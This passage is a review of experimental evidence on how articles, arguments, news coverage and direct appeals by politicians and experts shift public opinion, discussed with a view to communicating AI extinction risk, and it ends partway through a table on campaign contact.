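A single article or clip might change views less today, because more people have already heard the idea that AI could cause extinction. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that the share of Americans who named AI without prompting as a possible cause of extinction rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Otto calls the measure rough and says some participants didn't take the questions seriously.

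### Written arguments, with and without replies

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, reports much smaller changes. The group polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, read one of eleven short arguments, and answered again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

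One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity but arguing only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third worst at raising risk estimates, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Evidently, many participants did not judge the arguments closely, or rated them on how pleasant they were to read.

In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that people will build highly competent AIs, which will gain power and use it in ways that conflict with human welfare. Two of the counterarguments are that AI may not tend to have harmful goals and that the argument seems to apply equally to corporations. After reading an argument with its counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change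 them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall.

A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would happen by chance only about once in 80 tries. But AI Impacts compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people to read an argument with or without replies, and the first round had only 40 people. The organisers describe the exercise as "small and scrappy".

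People who warn about AI in their own posts and videos can leave out the other side, while journalists often quote somebody who disagrees. If the result holds up, a balanced news report could therefore leave its readers less worried than they were before, even if it contains the same warning. A commenter suggested testing whether following each counterargument with a response restores the warning's effect. That would be closer to a real debate, where the person giving the warning can answer the critic.

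The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned that experts put, for example, a 5% chance on human extinction, performed worst. The commenter suggested that many participants had started with a higher figure and moved towards 5%. This is plausible, since the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

The answer format also affected people's estimates. People changed their estimates more often, in both directions, when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice. They gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "less than 1%". Two studies with different answer formats can therefore report different levels of concern even if their respondents are equally concerned.

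Asking people directly whether their views have changed probably gives inflated figures. In a pilot by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said they were more concerned. That is about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main poll. Differences in the materials may explain part of the gap, but people who have just read a warning may also say it worked out of politeness.

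Experts might respond differently, because many already know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly gave AI researchers and engineers one of four readings. Three were warnings, one each by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED news report about preventing malicious use of AI, served as the control because it did not discuss extinction or human-level AI. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading.

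Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and the personal warnings did no better than the news report. Participants found Russell's piece the most convincing. Field suggests that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text rarely changes. Another explanation is that the study was too small. Of the 111 people who took part, 87 continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed an effect as large as those found in studies of the public. Many of the experts also had gaps in their knowledge of the subject. For example, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation.

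### Fear, hope and headlines

Larger experiments with control groups give firmer results. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One version focused on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

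The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. In the group assigned to it, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high" on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Everyone in that group saw the article, so the persuasion rate is 7/98, or about 7% of the people who would not have given that rating otherwise. The share who rated the risk "extremely low" was a third of the share in the control group.

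All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article also thought regulation would work better and found the article more credible. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The fearful and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk.

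Roniger concludes that fear was the main reason the fearful article raised perceived risk. This conclusion is less certain than the comparison between groups, because she randomised which article people read, not how they felt. People who already thought AI dangerous may have felt more afraid while reading. Otto noted that, with only one article per emotion, some other difference between the articles could also explain the results. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and says in a later comment that it is hard to base solid recommendations on this study alone.

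In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

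In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read five headlines with their opening lines about existential risks from AI. Other groups read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. The experiments test press coverage in the brief form in which many people see the news.

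In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third, the rise was 0.25 points on the same scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests can look significant by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Both rises on the five-point scale remained significant after the adjustment, but the rise on the ten-point scale did not.

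The experiments found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracted people from AI's immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller, uncertain amount in the third. The best evidence for distraction came from the second, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

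Hoes and Gilardi give good reason to doubt that extinction headlines make readers care less about present harms. But their main questions let people rate every danger highly, while front pages and legislative timetables have limited room, so extinction risk could still crowd out present harms there. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues for focusing on such concrete harms to mobilise the public.

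An experiment in May 2024 found larger effects with an invented news article. The researchers gave 877 Americans an article of about 400 words on what could go wrong with AI, such as serious errors, more surveillance and students who never learn to write. Another 829 read an article of similar length about AI's benefits. Everyone saw a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group of 1,330 saw nothing else. Compared with the control group, readers of the negative article rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower on a seven-point scale. The positive article raised the rating by 0.40 points.

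Support for developing AI further fell by 0.67 points after the negative article, while support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21. The articles' measured effects are probably somewhat too large, because the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. This removed some of the least attentive people from the article groups but not from the control group, which had no article to read.

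### The "Doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a longer text in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether wording that makes AI sound human affects what people think of it. Among 718 Americans who read neutral articles, the wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave another group a packet called "Doomsday", with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

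Hou and colleagues compared 97 people's answers before and after they read the Doomsday packet. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the answers are if the packet had an effect than if it had none. Agreement that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of 147,324. Confidence that testing can make AI safe also fell, with a factor of about 37. The evidence favoured little or no change in whether people blamed users or developers for harms, and in whether they expected AI to replace human workers.

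People came away thinking worse of AI in general, but Hou and colleagues couldn't tell whether they had become more worried about humans losing control of it, the outcome in the study closest to existential risk.

The result for safety testing is less certain than a factor of 37 implies. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they always asked the same set first. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The readers of the neutral packets could have served as a control group, but the Doomsday analysis doesn't use them. This problem doesn't affect the result for AI's impact on society, which rests on a single question.

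### From paid readers to ordinary audiences

These studies use different scales, so the next table also gives each change as a share of its scale's range. The comparison is rough, because a point of worry isn't the same as a point of estimated probability.

| What people read or watched | Compared with | Outcome | Change | Share of scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One article or video (Existential Risk Observatory, first study) | Own earlier answer | Probability of extinction | +6.8 on 0–100 | 7% |
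| One short argument (AI Impacts) | Own earlier answer | Probability of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 on 0–100 | 1% |
| Five headlines and opening lines (Hoes and Gilardi) | No headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.25 to +0.28 on 1–5 | 6–7% |
| The same headlines (Hoes and Gilardi) | No headlines | The same | +0.31 on 1–10 | 3% |
| Invented negative article, 2024 | Definition of AI only | AI's effects on daily life | −0.80 on 1–7 | 13% |
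| The same article | Definition of AI only | Support for regulation | +0.21 on 1–7 | 4% |

The studies without a control group don't consistently show bigger effects than the others, so their weaknesses don't explain the whole range of results. Differences in the materials probably explain some of it. The largest change came when people read a full article about everyday harms and then answered questions about the same parts of life. On questions about extinction, one item usually moved average answers by 1% to 7% of the scale. A single warning can therefore shift what people think. The studies don't show whether a direct appeal or a news report shifts views more, because most of the items were press coverage or mixed, and no study compared the two using the same argument.

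All of these figures come from people whom researchers paid to concentrate on the material. Hou and colleagues paid $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average, tested readers after each article, and excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly. Outside an experiment, most people who come across an article read only the headline. Similarly, only about 15% of viewers watched all of The Inside View's most popular TikTok.

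Paid study participants also answer questions within minutes of seeing an article or clip, before they have had time to forget it and usually without hearing a counterargument. Some of them would never have chosen to read or watch it, and they may be easier to persuade than its usual audience.

Experiments can also underestimate effects, because they leave out any trust an audience has built up in a speaker over years, later conversations and further exposure. But inattention alone greatly reduces the effect of a single article that people happen to come across. Suppose an article raises the average estimate of extinction risk by 7 points among people who finish it and has no effect on anyone else. If 15% of those who come across it finish it, the average rises by about 1 point across everyone who comes across it. If that group is 3% of adults, the national average rises by about 0.03 points.

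The true figure could be somewhat higher, because people who stop after the headline may still be influenced by it. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read only headlines and opening lines, and their answers changed.

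## What news outlets change: field experiments on knowledge, attitudes and public discussion

Suppose newspapers print twice as many stories about AI risk in a month when public worry about AI also rises. The stories may have caused the worry, editors may have assigned the stories because the public was already worried, or an alarming new model may have caused both. News outlets choose stories they expect their audience to want, and people choose outlets that suit them, so a link between coverage and opinion doesn't show which caused the other.

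Researchers could settle the question by controlling what real outlets publish, but editors almost never allow that. Even if they did, a national story can reach anyone, and people who miss it may hear about it from friends, so a control group is hard to find.

### Three extra articles and a coin flip

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, got around both obstacles. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to cooperate, including The Nation, Ms. Magazine and High Country News. Thirty-three of these joined the main experiments, and the others helped with trial runs.

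King and colleagues couldn't keep part of the country from seeing the news, so they compared weeks instead of people. For each experiment they chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or education. Two to five outlets volunteered, agreed on a narrower subject within that area, and each prepared an article about it. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in the area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the outlets would publish. In the other week the outlets carried on as usual. A surprise event could still disturb any one experiment, but the coin flip made it equally likely to fall in the publication week or the other week.

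They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles in the policy area during the chosen weeks and 7.72 during the others, so the experiments measure the effect of about three extra articles.

On the first day, Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%. The effect then shrank to about zero by the sixth day. Over the whole period, people wrote 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's posts or 10.4% of a normal week's. About 3,300 more people than usual posted on the first day. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for men and women.

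The effect varied widely between experiments. In the median experiment, first-day discussion was only about 5% higher in the week of publication. In the most extreme one it was about ten times as high, and in at least a quarter of the experiments it was lower. King and colleagues stopped collecting data once the result was statistically significant, and they say that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice their best estimate of 63%, so the true figure could be a good deal smaller.

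### Posting is not the same as changing your mind

The 13,166 posts amount to about one for every 19,000 of the nearly 250 million adults in the United States at the time. Most people who saw the articles presumably said nothing in public, and the experiments did not measure what they thought. Many of the posts also took little effort to make. In a sample of 200 that King and colleagues checked by hand, 90 were retweets and 28 came from bots, though bots were equally common in both kinds of week.

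Among posts that expressed an opinion, the share agreeing with the articles rose by about 2.3 percentage points. King and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. The articles prompted both supporters and opponents to post, and the share would also have risen if supporters were more eager to speak up. Still, people who read the posts, including journalists and politicians, may treat them as a sign of what the public wants.

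### True and false news on a German website

In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) studied how news affects its readers by working with Focus Online, which calls itself Germany's largest news portal. About 45% of the country's adult internet users visit it at least once a month.

Anand and colleagues wanted to know how much readers depend on an outlet's editors to get the facts right. Testing this requires a comparison with readers whose editors got the facts wrong, but a reputable outlet doesn't publish false stories on purpose, so the researchers built a copy of the Focus Online homepage. They invited visitors to join an experiment without telling them its subject, and randomly gave each person one of four versions of the page. The story was either true or false, and it appeared either as ordinary news or as sponsored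 content, which an outside party pays to place on the site. The sponsored version carried the name of TruthExpress.de, an outlet the researchers had invented. A bread recipe filled whichever position, news or sponsored, the story did not.

As soon as participants clicked or scrolled, the page closed and they answered one question each about a fact, an attitude and a policy. The researchers then told them which stories were false. They ran the experiment on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, with 3,251 to 4,296 people each time.

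In the crime experiment, the true story reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false one reported that it had risen. Each was only a few sentences long. When the stories appeared as news, 68.5% of people who saw the true one correctly said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one, a difference of 33.3 percentage points. When the same stories appeared as sponsored content, the difference was 23.7 points. The stories on the other three topics also had large effects on knowledge, and these were somewhat larger for news than for sponsored content.

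The 33-point gap between participants who saw the true story and those who saw the false one overstates how much people learn from an accurate story, because everyone in the experiment saw a story about crime. If half of the participants would have answered correctly without seeing either story, the true story raised that share by about 18 points and the false one lowered it by about 15. Participants also answered within moments of seeing the headline, and the factual question nearly repeated it.

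Sponsored content is like a direct channel in that no journalist selects or edits it. It did about 70% as well as news at informing people, although nobody had heard of TruthExpress.de. Some of the gap may come from the layout, because the news story was at the top left of the page and the sponsored one at the top right. But the sponsor also had access to Focus Online's audience and possibly benefited from its credibility, and a person posting from their own account would have neither advantage.

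The stories had almost no effect on attitudes or policy preferences for any topic, whether they appeared as news or as sponsored content. This may partly be because some of the questions were only loosely related to the stories. After reading about national crime figures, participants said how safe they felt walking alone in their neighbourhood after dark, and whether the authorities should be allowed to use facial recognition in public places. People can learn that crime has fallen in Germany and still be nervous on their own street. The unemployment experiment is harder to explain in this way. When asked whether the German economy was strong, participants who had just read that unemployment had fallen by 7% gave nearly the same answers as those who had read that it had risen by 7%.

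Both sets of results can be right because the studies measured different things. King and colleagues counted what a small, vocal minority wrote after several outlets had published and promoted whole articles, while Anand and colleagues asked ordinary readers for their opinions after they had glanced at a homepage. Thousands of people can respond to a story by saying what they already thought, and many others can learn a fact from it, without the average opinion changing.

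### Does it matter who publishes the story?

The success of TruthExpress.de suggests that an outlet doesn't need a reputation to inform people. *The Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* (Peterson and Allamong, 2022) found much the same for persuasion. It reports five experiments in two surveys of 6,042 and 5,068 Americans. Some people read an article under the name of a familiar outlet, either USA Today or a large newspaper from their state. Others read it under the name of an unfamiliar outlet, which was a partisan local website, the Russian state broadcaster RT or a made-up newspaper. A control group read nothing. The table gives the effects on opinion in standard deviations.

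| Subject of the article | Familiar outlet | Unfamiliar outlet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor state tax policy (first survey) | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Political polarisation | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| False claims of voter fraud in 2020 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Poor state tax policy (second survey) | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Threat of cyberattacks | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All five combined | 0.11 | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is about five percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The familiar outlets did better only in the first tax experiment, and that advantage disappeared when Peterson and Allamong repeated the experiment. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the lack of a consistent difference, since 74% of those tested could say which outlet the article had come from.

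Peterson and Allamong think this is because people give unknown outlets the benefit of the doubt and no longer trust well-known ones very much. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust was 0.51 for the familiar outlets and 0.44 for the unfamiliar ones. This weakens, but doesn't rule out, the Existential Risk Observatory's suggestion that trust explained why some articles about AI moved people more than others. Peterson and Allamong avoided familiar outlets that divide the parties, such as Fox News, for which differences in trust are much larger.

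A familiar name affected whether people wanted to read an article far more than how much the article persuaded them. Given a menu of outlets, participants picked familiar ones 38% of the time and unfamiliar ones 14%. If people read only what they picked, familiar outlets would shift average opinion by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.38 × 0.11) and unfamiliar ones by about 0.01 (0.14 × 0.10). Yet people who had avoided an unfamiliar outlet were just as persuaded when the researchers showed them its article anyway. An unknown person warning about AI may also struggle mainly to get people's attention. The comparison is loose because all of these articles were professionally written and looked like ordinary news.

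Unlike Anand and colleagues, Peterson and Allamong found that attitudes changed. Their participants read an article that often argued for a conclusion, such as that the state's taxes were bad, and then answered several questions about that conclusion. The German participants saw a short factual report and had to draw any conclusions themselves.

### Years of Fox News and a month of CNN

A single story is a small part of the news anyone sees. The introduction of Fox News provides better evidence of the effects years of coverage can have, because cable companies added the channel at different times in otherwise similar places. Fox News began in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in about 20% of American towns with cable. Its availability depended partly on the local cable company. AT&T Broadband offered it in 32.5% of the towns it served, and Adelphia, which reached a deal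 later, offered it in 7.5%.

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared election results in 9,256 towns. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns that had received Fox News than in similar towns that hadn't. They estimate that this amounted to about 200,000 votes nationwide, which they think probably decided the very close 2000 election. Towns that later got Fox News had not been drifting towards the Republicans before it arrived, so the channel is a more likely cause than an existing trend. However, the study wasn't randomised, so its result depends on choosing suitable towns to compare, and an earlier draft had found no effect.

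The persuasion rate, here the share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox News convinced to vote Republican, depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. It is 3% to 8% if viewers are all those who remembered watching in the past week, and 11% to 28% if they are only the much smaller group whose diaries recorded at least one full half-hour. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, which builds on the same data, gives a baseline estimate of 4% to 8%. Some of the Republican gain came from people who would otherwise not have voted, and they may already have had conservative views.

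In their cable news experiment, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers who were willing to watch another network, and randomly chose about 40% of them to receive $15 an hour for watching CNN in the evening. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020 (Lempinen, 2022, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*). To earn the money, participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes. Broockman and Kalla told EGAP that participants got 12.4 of 15 questions right on average.

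The paid group learned things that Fox News had seldom covered. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that they were six points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and six points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Their support for voting by mail was seven points higher. But their rating of Donald Trump fell by only about three points, and their choice of candidate didn't change. Lempinen reports that their attitudes to climate change, race and policing hardly changed.

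As in the German results, beliefs about facts changed more than political loyalties. The rise in support for voting by mail is an exception. CNN had treated voting by mail as safe and Fox News had linked it to fraud, so a viewer's opinion of the policy depended on which account they believed. Coverage may shift a policy preference more easily when the preference rests on one disputed fact.

These changes took more than 20 hours of viewing to produce, and many had faded two months later. The results also come from people who would accept money to watch a channel they disliked. Few Americans get nearly this much news from the other side. Research summarised in National Affairs found that about 15% of Americans watch more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that most of these viewers stay with one channel.

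### Agenda-setting

Broockman and Kalla also found that the paid group was far less likely than the others to say that the issues Fox News emphasised were important, and considered COVID-19 a more important threat. Researchers call this influence agenda-setting, meaning that the press affects which issues people consider important by covering some more than others. Most people cannot judge for themselves how serious a national problem is, so they may take the amount of coverage as a guide. They can also more easily recall an issue they heard about yesterday when a pollster asks about the country's problems.

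The two networks emphasized very different topics that month. Fortune (2022) reports that CNN devoted over 10,000 words to the severity of COVID-19, while Fox News devoted about 700. Fox News devoted over 15,000 words to Democrats' support for extreme racial ideologies and protests, compared with 1,300 on CNN. Viewers of the two networks could therefore form different priorities even if everything they heard was true.

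On this evidence, the press changes which issues people think about more readily than it changes their opinions. But the first can affect the second, because people judge a politician partly on the issues they have in mind. Someone who starts to think more about the pandemic may rate the president lower without changing their opinion of how he handled it. This could explain part of the three-point fall in Trump's rating.

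The Twitter experiments are consistent with agenda-setting, but they measured discussion, not how important people thought an issue was. They also suggest that the effect of a few articles is brief. An issue probably stays prominent only if journalists keep finding new reasons to write about it.

### How far this carries over to AI risk

None of these field studies was about AI. If people's views on AI are less settled than their views on crime or taxes, a news story could move them more, and Peterson and Allamong's results point this way. Their articles on state taxes, which few people follow closely, moved opinion by about half the usual gap between Republicans and Democrats, while their articles on polarisation and voter fraud moved it by only 4% to 6% of that gap. But the tax articles may simply have been more persuasive. Experiments with articles about AI usually moved answers about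 extinction by 1% to 7% of the scale. They show that views on AI can change, but they used different measures, so they can't show that those views change more easily than others.

Weakly held views can also move back. A reader whose first article on AI risk was alarming may find the next, more reassuring one equally convincing.

The large effects on knowledge may not carry over to AI risk in the same form. German readers could accept a fall in crime as fact because the police had counted the crimes. No such data exist for a future catastrophe, so readers of news about AI risk mostly learn that some people expect one and others don't. A reader can learn that Jacob Coxon warned of disaster when he left Anthropic and still think he is wrong. News coverage is therefore likely to make people aware of the debate faster than it makes them agree with either side.

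In King and colleagues' experiments, the articles added 13,166 posts on the wider policy area but only about 570 on their exact subject. If AI works in the same way, a story about extinction will mostly start conversations about AI in general, including jobs, schoolwork and electricity bills. AI could then rise on the public's list of concerns while the risk of extinction stays near the bottom.

King and colleagues' method could directly test whether press coverage of AI risk shifts public opinion. Several outlets could prepare articles on AI risk and flip a coin to choose which of two weeks to publish them in, while pollsters survey people in both weeks. Three extra articles in small magazines would probably change a national poll too little to detect, so the test would need much larger outlets or many more weeks.

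## What direct appeals by leaders, candidates and experts change

Someone who makes a case in person can choose which points to raise, answer questions and draw on any trust the audience already has in them. Political scientists have tested such appeals by politicians in randomised experiments. For AI risk, the nearest evidence is Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, which had no control group but recorded how much each person already knew.

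### The Harvard talk and its newcomers

Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 points, but the change varied greatly with how familiar people were with the arguments.

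| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Random changes in people's answers probably don't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose. Nine of the 15 newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all nine changes would be increases once in 512 tries. The newcomers also hadn't started with lower estimates than everyone else, so they didn't have more room to rise.

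The size of the rise is less certain. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range. A change from 59% to 61% would therefore count as a 20-point rise. The newcomers who changed their answer went up by 20 points on average, or about one range.

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, which would happen only about 1% of the time if experts were as likely to do so as the rest of the audience. Two lowered their estimates, which is far too few to show that the talk backfired with experts.

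Besides relying on an audience that chose to come and a speaker who co-wrote the study, the survey is weakened by asking people only after the talk how much they had known beforehand. Someone who had just changed their mind might decide that they hadn't known much after all, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were. Social pressure may also affect newcomers more, since they have less reason to trust their first answer.

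At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, but Soares could answer each one, and the audience's estimates of AI risk rose. When AI Impacts gave people arguments together with counterarguments, more of them lowered their estimates than raised them. This contrast fits the idea that answering objections restores a warning's effect, although the two audiences had little in common.

### Letters from state legislators

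Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, persuaded eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest to let them randomise real letters to constituents. They first surveyed voters on four issues on which their legislator had taken a side. The legislators then wrote, on official letterhead, to randomly chosen voters about an issue on which those voters did not already agree with them. A week after the letters arrived, interviewers phoned for what seemed an unrelated survey. People who don't connect the survey with the letter have little reason to give the answer the legislator would like, so this design avoids much of the social pressure at Harvard.

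In the first experiment, in 2013, one legislator sent letters to about half of 1,146 voters and nothing to the rest. The letter made people 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with him. Broockman and Butler reinterviewed only 395 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from under 1 point to about 12.

Many recipients probably never read the letter. Just over half of the people who were sent one remembered getting mail from the legislator that year, compared with 20% of those who were not sent one. If the letter influenced only the extra 30% of recipients who remembered it, it raised agreement among them by about 22 points (6.5/0.30). That estimate is probably too high, because people can be influenced by a letter and forget where the idea came from.

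The second experiment, in 2014, tested whether the arguments in the letters mattered. Seven other legislators wrote about 17 issues, including the minimum wage, medical marijuana and driving licences for undocumented immigrants. Some constituents got a letter that stated the legislator's position with only a general assurance that it would do good. Others got the same statement with detailed reasons. The reasons for a state pension plan, for example, included the success of the existing fund for public employees and the number of Americans with no retirement savings. A control group got a letter about local achievements, with no position in it.

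The short letter raised agreement by 4.5 points and the long one by 3.2. Neither figure is statistically significant, but the short letter had a significant effect on a scale that also counted people who went from disagreeing to being undecided. Broockman and Butler detected no additional effect from the longer arguments. Either constituents were willing to adopt their legislator's position without hearing the reasons, or they didn't read them.

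The legislators did not lose support by writing to people who disagreed with them. Broockman and Butler could rule out a fall of more than about 3% of the approval scale. In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014), Butler said he would expect better-known politicians, such as a president or a member of Congress, to have larger effects.

If AI policy works in the same way, a legislator who writes in favour of pausing AI development could persuade some constituents to support a pause without changing how likely they think extinction is. A researcher such as Jacob Coxon has no constituents, and these experiments don't test whether people defer to his expertise as they defer to a legislator's office.

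### Online meetings with members of Congress

Unlike a letter, a live meeting lets people ask questions and get answers. Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015) studied such meetings in *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*. In 2006, five Republican and seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives held 19 online sessions on immigration, each with about 20 constituents. The constituents typed questions and the member answered aloud for 35 minutes, then left the constituents to talk among themselves for another 25.

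Minozzi and colleagues recruited people who were willing to attend a meeting and randomly invited some of them. Everyone received the same background reading, so any difference between the groups came from the meeting.

A week later, the meetings had moved attendees 14% of the scale towards their representative's position on citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Trust in the representative rose by 12% of its scale, and the share of attendees intending to vote for the representative rose by about 14 percentage points. Opinions on the level of legal immigration, which the meetings barely touched, moved by only 3%, a change that could be due to chance. Both opinions should have moved if attendees had simply come to like their representative and so adopted all of his or her views.

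In 2008, Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, discussed the treatment of terrorism suspects with 175 constituents in a single meeting. Attending moved people towards his position on waterboarding by 9% of the scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. It did not move them towards his position on closing the Guantánamo Bay prison, a subject nobody brought up.

In conversation, politicians persuaded people outside their party about as much as those in it. Minozzi and colleagues warn that their results apply to people who were willing to attend, had read the background material and were paid for their time.

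The meetings with members of Congress changed opinions when compared with a control group. The Harvard talk had a similar format and a similarly willing audience, which makes it more plausible that part of the six-point rise there was real.

But these meetings reach very few people. A representative who met 20 constituents every working day would meet about 5,000 a year, which is less than 1% of the adults in a typical congressional district. Even if each meeting moved attendees' opinions by 14% of the scale, the district's average would move by only about 0.1% of the scale. A recording reaches more people, but they can't ask questions, and they may not watch for 35 minutes.

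### Presidential appeals

Presidents can address far more people than a representative can meet, but there is less evidence that presidents persuade their audiences. Edwards analysed hundreds of opinion polls in *On Deaf Ears* and found that presidents typically fail to change public opinion, even on their highest priorities. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Presidential Speeches Do?* (2011) gives two examples from his work, both about Ronald Reagan, who was nicknamed the "Great Communicator". Reagan could not shift opinion on aid to the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, and support for more defence spending fell soon after he called for it.

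The second example is weaker evidence than it looks. People who want more defence spending may stop wanting it once spending rises, and a speech could have persuaded some of them before then. Changes between polls taken before and after a speech also reflect whatever else happened in between.

Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, also concluded that presidents' public appeals have little direct effect on public opinion. He drew on social media data, news coverage and natural experiments, in which outside events determine who gets a message, much as random assignment would. He argues that presidents make these appeals anyway to send a signal to Congress, according to Wesleyan University's announcement of his talk, *Signaling not Persuasion* (2016).

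Some evidence goes against this. *The Short-Term Effect of Going Public* uses surveys that question the same people before and after a speech, and reports that opinion moves towards the president, most of all among people who watched. Both findings could be true. If 10% of adults watch a speech and it moves them by 5 points, national opinion moves by half a point, which is too little for the polls Edwards used to detect. But people chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been readier to agree with the president.

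So far, the evidence does not support Butler's expectation that more prominent politicians would have larger effects. Presidents mostly campaign on issues that already divide the parties, and nearly everyone has a firm opinion of the president. State legislators wrote about subjects such as pension plans to people who often knew little about the plan or the legislator. Someone who warns about AI risk resembles the legislators in that the subject is fairly new to most people. It is harder to say how well known the speaker should be, because a famous speaker reaches a larger audience but also more people who have already decided not to listen.

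### Campaign contact and advertisements

Election campaigns have produced the largest body of experiments on political persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and added nine of their own on doorstep visits. The table gives the averages for the existing experiments.

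| What the campaign tried to influence | Average effect on votes (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary election | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

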